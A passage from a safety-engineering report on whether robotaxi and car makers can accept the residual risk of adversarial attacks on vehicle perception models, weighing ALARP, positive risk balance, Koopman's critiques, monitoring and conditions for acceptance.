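The standards cover the sticker and the placard least well. A company's safety team can regard them as deliberate and therefore a matter for security, while the security team can reply that nobody has entered an electronic system. Each team would have a defensible reading of its own standard. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine HARA and TARA, arguing that neither analysis fully covers the failures of neural networks.

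The manufacturer should be responsible for this risk, because it chooses the model, the other sensors and how the car responds to an alarm. Regulation No. 155 already makes it responsible for managing risks from its suppliers, so it cannot transfer that responsibility to the company that trained the model. It should name one person responsible for adversarial inputs in both the safety case and the cybersecurity assessment, although the rules described here do not clearly require this.

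A road authority can remove a sticker, but vehicle regulations place no duties on it, and it may not know that a harmless-looking sticker affects some cars. The manufacturer may find out first, for instance when several of its cars misread the same sign. Requiring manufacturers to report such findings to the road authority would cost little compared with most technical defences.

Even when it is clear which manufacturer is responsible for a vehicle's safety, that manufacturer may close. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what happens when a manufacturer ceases operations and can no longer meet its post-deployment safety duties (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Without a successor, nobody would update the perception model in those cars if someone later published a pattern that fooled it.

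## The argument for accepting the remaining risk, premise by premise

Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criterion, the threshold or rule by which it judges a residual risk tolerable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that nobody has yet specified what level of risk is reasonable for such vehicles. A manufacturer therefore has to defend its criterion as well as show that the car meets it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) likewise describes "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number.

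### Four ways to justify a threshold

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 lists four rationales from which a developer can derive an acceptance criterion, and permits others.

A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) when any further measure would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. To meet this standard, a robotaxi company that already has a map of stop signs would have to check the camera's results against it, but might not have to install eight graphics processors in each car to run a certified defence.

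The rule often known by the French abbreviation GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good as an existing one. New perception software, for instance, would have to resist a given set of attacks at least as well as the version it replaces. This prevents a decline, but the standard is low if the first version is weak.

Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group with the lowest mortality. Suppose, with invented figures, that this rate is one in 10,000 a year and the permitted fraction is 5%. Robotaxis could then add a yearly risk of death of one in 200,000 per person, or five deaths a year in a city of a million people.

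A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 accepted technically unavoidable risks as long as the balance is positive. Betschinske and colleagues read an example in ISO 21448 this way. An emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

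B = M / A

where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the system may brake unnecessarily once every 2 million kilometres.

The example's test of whether a car meets this limit assumes that incidents of unnecessary braking are independent and occur at a constant rate. Someone who projects a false pedestrian onto a road breaks both assumptions. A fleet could drive 100 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily, then have 50 cars brake at the projection in one evening, and still just meet the limit on average.

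Any estimate of total risk has the same difficulty. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the usual method, which multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure for each driving scenario and adds the results. For attacks, exposure depends on what people decide to do, so traffic statistics cannot supply it.

### A safety case for adversarial attacks

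In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain that a safety case consists of claims, evidence, and a rationale that connects them. They call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A robotaxi company might claim that adversarial inputs add no unacceptable risk to its service in one city, and support that claim with six premises.

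| Premise | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare and difficult | No recorded attacks, low transfer rates on cars on sale | Future attackers resemble present ones |
| The vehicle absorbs most attacks | Tests in which a fooled model did not lead to a dangerous manoeuvre | The tests included attacks designed for the whole vehicle |
| Crude sabotage is easier and already tolerated | Missing signs, blocked roads | Attacks on models add no new kind of harm |
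| Further reduction costs too much | Computing time, lost accuracy | The company has already taken the cheap measures |
| The fleet saves more lives than attacks take | Crash statistics | The comparison is fair, and so is the distribution of harm |
| Monitoring will reveal any change | Incident reports, vehicle data | Attacks leave traces |

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the argument that a measure reduces risk from the argument that the evidence for it deserves trust. One way to test whether it does is to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. *The missing link* (2021), which offers a template for the perception part of a safety case, warns that rigour is hard to ensure when steps of the argument are informal, and this applies to most of the premises above.

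Researchers working on security-informed safety cases look for defeaters by assuming malice. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues mark each assumption in a finished safety case that a malicious person could break. In their example, the safety case for a takeaway coffee cup assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, which is reasonable for accidents but not if someone can tamper with the packages in storage. They then rewrite the claims so that the same measures cover accidents and tampering, instead of adding a separate security argument that nobody compares with the safety argument.

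Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, applied similar reasoning to a self-driving golf cart. They listed a hardware fault and tampering with the lens as possible causes of the hazard "no image from the camera", which could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. They recommended checking that the camera works and that the image quality is good. These checks would catch a covered lens but probably not a sharp image of an adversarial patch, so analysts have to consider each kind of tampering separately.

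### "Attacks are rare and difficult"

By the end of January 2026, no one had recorded an attack on a vehicle's onboard AI systems. Adversarial patterns built without access to a car's software also mostly failed on four commercially available cars. The premise reasonably describes the present, although the lack of recorded attacks cannot rule out an attack rate high enough to matter.

The claim that attacks are rare and the claim that they are difficult need separate evidence. If attacks are rare only because nobody has had a motive, we can't infer from the record how well the cars would resist an attack.

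How difficult an attack is depends on the attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy a vehicle that is on sale and test attacks on it. A robotaxi may not be for sale, but an attacker can ride in one or watch how it reacts at a junction. The attacker can also adapt after each failure, whereas the company may not learn that anyone has tried.

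Published patterns make attacks easier, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect protective measures to weaken as attackers' capabilities and technology change. Installed equipment may therefore have a shorter useful life.

The company can reply that it will reassess the risk when someone publishes a working pattern. That is convincing for a robotaxi fleet, which its operator can withdraw overnight. It is less convincing for private cars, which may stay on the road for 15 years and whose owners may not install updates. The premise can justify accepting the risk for a limited period, but not for the life of the vehicle.

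### "The vehicle absorbs most attacks"

A company could reasonably cite the simulations in which attacks on a stop sign never made the car cross the stop line, but patterns designed to attack the whole vehicle often made it cross.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing the right moment. Its attack, RoboTack, selects when and how to slightly alter the images from one camera. In simulation, RoboTack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%), while random attacks caused none. It forced emergency braking in 75.2% of runs, compared with 2.3% for random attacks.

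RoboTack requires malware inside the car, so these rates do not apply to sticker attacks. The comparison matters more than the rates because it suggests that a car that copes with randomly timed disturbances may still fail when an attacker waits until there is little time to brake. An attacker at the roadside can get some of this advantage by choosing a blind junction or a narrow crossing.

Newer vehicles may have more layers than the simulated ones, but the extra layers help only if one attack cannot defeat several of them. The premise is strongest where the company has tested the deployed vehicle against adaptive attacks and where another source, such as a map, also records the object. Maps do not show pedestrians, so the company could accept the risk for mapped stop signs and still lack good evidence for accepting it for people or temporary signs.

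### "Cutting down the sign would be easier"

Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can do it without using machine learning, by sawing off the stop sign, turning it round or covering it with a bin bag. Human drivers would miss the sign too, yet nobody requires ordinary cars to withstand this. Society relies on road crews to replace signs and on the police to catch the people who damage them. According to this argument, a sticker that fools a perception model adds little to a danger everyone already lives with.

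The comparison works well for an attacker who wants to do harm by any means and does not mind being noticed, because such a person has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern. It also helps in judging the laboratory results, since people in San Francisco and Denver have stopped robotaxis with traffic cones, without attacking a model.

It works less well for an attack that affects only automated cars. Many people notice a missing stop sign, and some will report it, but a sign with a few stickers still looks like a stop sign to them, so it may stay up for months. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5,000 vehicles pass a junction every day, including 100 robotaxis. A missing sign replaced after one day affects 5,000 approaches, while a patterned sign that stays up for 60 days affects 6,000, even though only one vehicle in 50 is vulnerable to it.

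Human drivers can also compensate for a missing stop sign by remembering it, or by slowing down because they cannot see into the crossing road. A perception model that misclassifies a stop sign as "speed limit 45" gives the car a positive reason to continue.

Sabotage is also harder to repeat on a large scale, because someone has to go to each junction with a saw and risk arrest each time. A pattern file can spread to thousands of people, who can put up stickers in seconds. They may face little legal risk if they leave the sign undamaged or use a projector.

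Bandur and colleagues argue that protection against accidents is not enough to deal with malice. A lid may stop coffee from spilling when someone knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid without the user noticing. Likewise, the people who could warn others about the patterned sign see nothing wrong with it.

"Tolerated" is also too strong a word for sabotage, because society accepts only the danger that remains after replacing signs and prosecuting offenders. A company that claims the same tolerance for adversarial inputs would need comparable measures, such as a way to find altered signs and have them removed. It should also show that its car can handle crude sabotage, such as the removal of a sign. A car that uses its map to stop at a junction where the sign is missing will probably also stop when stickers hide the sign from the camera, provided the camera's output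 cannot override the map.

The comparison with sabotage therefore justifies accepting the risk of attacks that are as conspicuous and local as sawing down a road sign, but not the risk of attacks that are selective, easy to copy or hard to trace.

### "Further protection costs too much"

Some defences slow the perception model considerably or make it less accurate on ordinary roads. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that overly cautious behaviour also makes a vehicle less useful, because it sacrifices mobility. For example, a car that stops whenever two sensors disagree may be useless as a taxi.

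These costs do not show that every further measure is too expensive. ALARP requires a judgement on each measure. In simplified form, a company should adopt a measure if

C ≤ g · V · ΔR

where C is the yearly cost, V the value placed on preventing one death, and ΔR the number of deaths the measure prevents each year. The factor g is greater than 1, so that the company may reject a measure only if the cost is clearly out of proportion.

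Suppose a monthly check of sensors and signs costs a fleet $500,000 a year and prevents 0.05 deaths. With V at $10 million and g at 3, the right-hand side is $1.5 million, so the company should pay for the checks. If attacks are ten times rarer than it assumed, the right-hand side falls to $150,000 and the checks look too expensive. (All these figures are invented.)

The cost premise therefore depends on the attack rate, which nobody knows. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes a similar problem for weaknesses that cause harm without an attacker. It proposes using ALARP to decide when developers can stop looking for dangerous scenarios, but leaves it to future research to find a good way of estimating the risk.

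A company can partly avoid the problem by starting with measures that also make ordinary driving safer. Comparing signs with a map helps when a lorry hides a sign, better stereo matching helps at fences with regular stripes, and clean sensors help in the rain. These benefits may justify a measure even if no attack happens. For a defence that helps only against attackers, the company should state the attack rate at which the defence becomes worthwhile, so that others can challenge the figure.

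### "The fleet saves more lives than attacks take"

If automated cars prevent many ordinary crashes, delaying them because of rare attacks could lead to more deaths. This is the strongest moral argument for accepting the risk, and it is also why demanding perfect protection would be unreasonable. Human drivers drive drunk and fall asleep, even though they cannot be fooled by the stickers that fool automated cars.

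The benefit can be compared with the harm from attacks. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and halves that rate. Human drivers would have caused about 13.5 deaths over that distance, so the fleet saves about 6.8 lives. Attacks cancel the benefit after

n = B / (s·h)

approaches to altered signs in a year. Here B is the number of lives saved, s the share of approaches on which the car runs the sign, and h the share of those violations that kill someone.

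If s is 10% and h is 1%, attacks cancel the benefit after about 6,800 approaches. If an adaptive attacker raises s to 70%, the number falls to about 970. If 100 of the fleet's taxis passed one altered sign every day, they would reach that number in ten days. The company would probably act sooner, since on average the first death would come after about 140 approaches. Even so, the premise depends heavily on finding the sign quickly.

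The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In early 2024, Koopman and Widen estimated that robotaxi companies needed perhaps a hundred times more mileage for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Fleets have grown since, but a major software update can make earlier results a poor guide to the new version. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that public crash data lack necessary information such as the miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from those data alone.

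A fair comparison must also use similar roads, weather and vehicles. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Koopman and Widen describe another problem, which they call a risk subsidy. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average old car even if its automated driving function drives it less safely than a human would. In that case, the benefit comes from the emergency braking and cannot justify the risk of attacks on the driving function.

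#### The same weakness in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, whereas the cars in a fleet usually run the same software. An incident in one car can therefore lead to improvements in all of them, but they also share the same weaknesses. Koopman and Widen warn that a common cause could lead to many severe crashes at once and invalidate forecasts that assume independent failures.

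An average death rate does not show the danger of a rare fleet-wide attack. Suppose one hazard kills one person every year, while a fleet-wide attack has a 1% chance each year of killing 100. Both cause an average of one death a year. But there is about a 90% chance that the fleet-wide attack will not occur in the first ten years, in which case the fleet's record will make the risk look harmless.

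When cars share a weakness, one update can protect them all, which is an advantage over human drivers. However, retraining a model and testing it against a new attack takes time, so the company needs measures it can take immediately, such as lowering speeds or avoiding certain junctions.

#### Who bears the risk

Passengers choose to take a robotaxi and benefit from the ride, but an attack that hides pedestrians from the perception model puts most of the danger on people outside the car, who made no such choice. The attacker can also choose the street and therefore, to some extent, the victims.

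Pedestrians never consented individually to human drivers either, and traffic could not operate if every bystander had to agree. Pedestrians also benefit if automated cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do. A public authority's decision is a reasonable substitute for individual consent, but only if the authority knows about the risk. If the manufacturer leaves adversarial inputs out of its documents, the authority has not accepted the risk from them on anyone's behalf.

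Who is harmed still matters even when total harm falls. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Suppose a fleet saves an average of six passengers and 0.8 pedestrians a year, while attacks kill one pedestrian a year. The fleet saves a net 5.8 lives a year, but pedestrian deaths rise by 0.2. Requiring a net benefit for each group is a fairer test, although the benefit is harder to measure for small groups.

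### Koopman's criticism of "absence of unreasonable risk"

The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this too low a standard. In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he compares it to calling food non-toxic, which does not mean the food is edible. He argues that, in practice, a car is safe under this definition if it is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

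Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, explains that recalls usually concern a specific defect that leads to crashes or dangerous behaviour. A car that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason may never be recalled. This point applies especially to attacks, because before the first incident there is no pattern of crashes to investigate, even if every car in the fleet has the same weakness.

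Koopman also argues that a positive risk balance is not enough. In his deliberately extreme example, automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call that acceptable. He therefore treats safety as a set of constraints, all of which a vehicle must meet. They include a positive risk balance, no substantial transfer of risk to an identifiable group, obedience to traffic rules unless there is good reason to deviate, and reasonable defensive driving.

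*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) redefines risk to cover patterns of losses as well as single losses, and to give weight to how much the consequences matter to the people affected. A loss counts regardless of who is to blame, so a crash caused by an attacker's stickers would count in the decision to deploy the car.

Nolte and colleagues answer that existing definitions of risk already allow this broader view, for example by treating mobility and legality as values that a vehicle can harm. They also point out that UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk by comparison with a competent and careful driver. That is a higher standard than avoiding a recall, so Koopman's criticism applies more to American practice than to these rules. However, the rules refer to the overall level of risk, so a manufacturer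 could still argue that fewer ordinary crashes make up for deaths from attacks. A separate constraint would rule out that argument.

Constraints can also be impossible to meet, since no manufacturer could guarantee that an attack will never kill anyone. Koopman asks for thresholds instead of perfection, and usually compares the car with a competent human. That comparison is unfavourable to a car that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, because people read the sign correctly. A more workable constraint might limit how many people one attack pattern could harm before the company stops or restricts the affected cars.

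### "Monitoring will reveal any change"

Wagner and Carlan attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case to detect when a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations, measure harm or danger directly. Leading indicators, such as perception failures, can give earlier warning. If an indicator shows that a claim has failed, the company may have to ground the fleet while it looks for the cause.

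Monitoring can work well against a sticker that many cars pass. If 70 of 100 taxis misread a mapped stop sign in one day, the company has 70 disagreements between camera and map at the same junction. Dirt or a parked van could cause the same cluster, but staff can look at the images to find the cause. A larger fleet has more cars that the sticker can fool, but it also makes the sticker easier to detect.

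Other attacks leave no cluster. Someone might aim a projector or laser at a single car and then drive away. If the car stores only the list of objects it detected, the attack may look like an ordinary perception failure in the record.

Saving the raw sensor data from the seconds before each violation or hard braking would preserve some of this evidence, but it would require storage and raise privacy concerns. It would also not identify every attack, so a cautious estimate of the attack rate would count unexplained perception failures as possible attacks.

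Responding quickly matters as much as detection, because the company learns of a weakness from lagging indicators only after a dangerous event, and a published attack pattern can spread before the company has finished its analysis. Monitoring supports the safety case only if the company has decided in advance what it will do after an alarm and how quickly.

### Conditions for accepting the risk

The premises hold only for certain attackers, places and periods, so a decision to accept the remaining risk has to specify which ones. The table separates conditions found in the literature from more specific requirements inferred from the premises.

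| Condition | Basis in the sources | Inferred requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A stated attacker | Bloomfield and colleagues define possible threat sources and their capabilities before analysing attacks | State the attacker's skill, budget, access and knowledge, including the use of published patterns |
| A bounded operating area | Wagner and Carlan tie the safety case to a defined environment; Koopman and Widen add that the car must respond safely when it leaves its limits | Exclude places where one fooled sensor could kill, such as blind junctions without a mapped stop sign |
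| Adaptive tests | Research on broken defences shows that tests must target the defence itself | Have an outside team attack the whole vehicle at road speed |
| Limits for each group | Koopman rules out a substantial transfer of risk to an identifiable group | Count deaths from attacks separately for passengers and people outside the car |
| An accountable owner | Salem and colleagues note that EU rules make the manufacturer define the criteria | Name one person who can restrict or stop the fleet |
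| Events that reopen the decision | Wagner and Carlan require a response when monitoring contradicts a claim | List the events in advance and set an expiry date |

The description of the attacker matters most because it determines what the tests have to include. A company might accept the risk from a person with a colour printer and a published pattern, but not claim protection against a team with lasers and a copy of the car's software. It would then have to explain why an attack by such a team is unlikely or what would limit the harm. If the company doesn't specify which attackers it means to protect against, it can later say that it never meant to cover whichever attack succeeded.

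The owner needs authority as well as a title. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) expect courts to scrutinise a manufacturer's safety argument after an incident. They recommend developing the argument together with the vehicle and maintaining it after release. A named owner could show what the company knew when it accepted the risk and why it did not reconsider sooner.

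Bloomfield and colleagues expect threats to change after deployment, but the sources do not give a list of events that should reopen an acceptance of adversarial attacks. The premises suggest at least these:

- Someone publishes an attack that works on the deployed model or a similar one.
- Several cars misread the same object, or a serious perception failure remains unexplained.
- An update changes the perception model, a sensor or the response to an alarm.
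- The service expands to new roads, higher speeds or a much larger fleet.
- The manufacturer can no longer maintain the model.

A company can reopen the decision without stopping every car. After a sign attack is published, a robotaxi company could avoid unmapped junctions and reduce speeds while it tests its model. If the attack hides pedestrians, there may be no safe route, and the company would have to suspend the service until it has evidence that another layer detects them. A manufacturer of private cars needs a similar option, such as switching off the automated function remotely, before it sells the first car.
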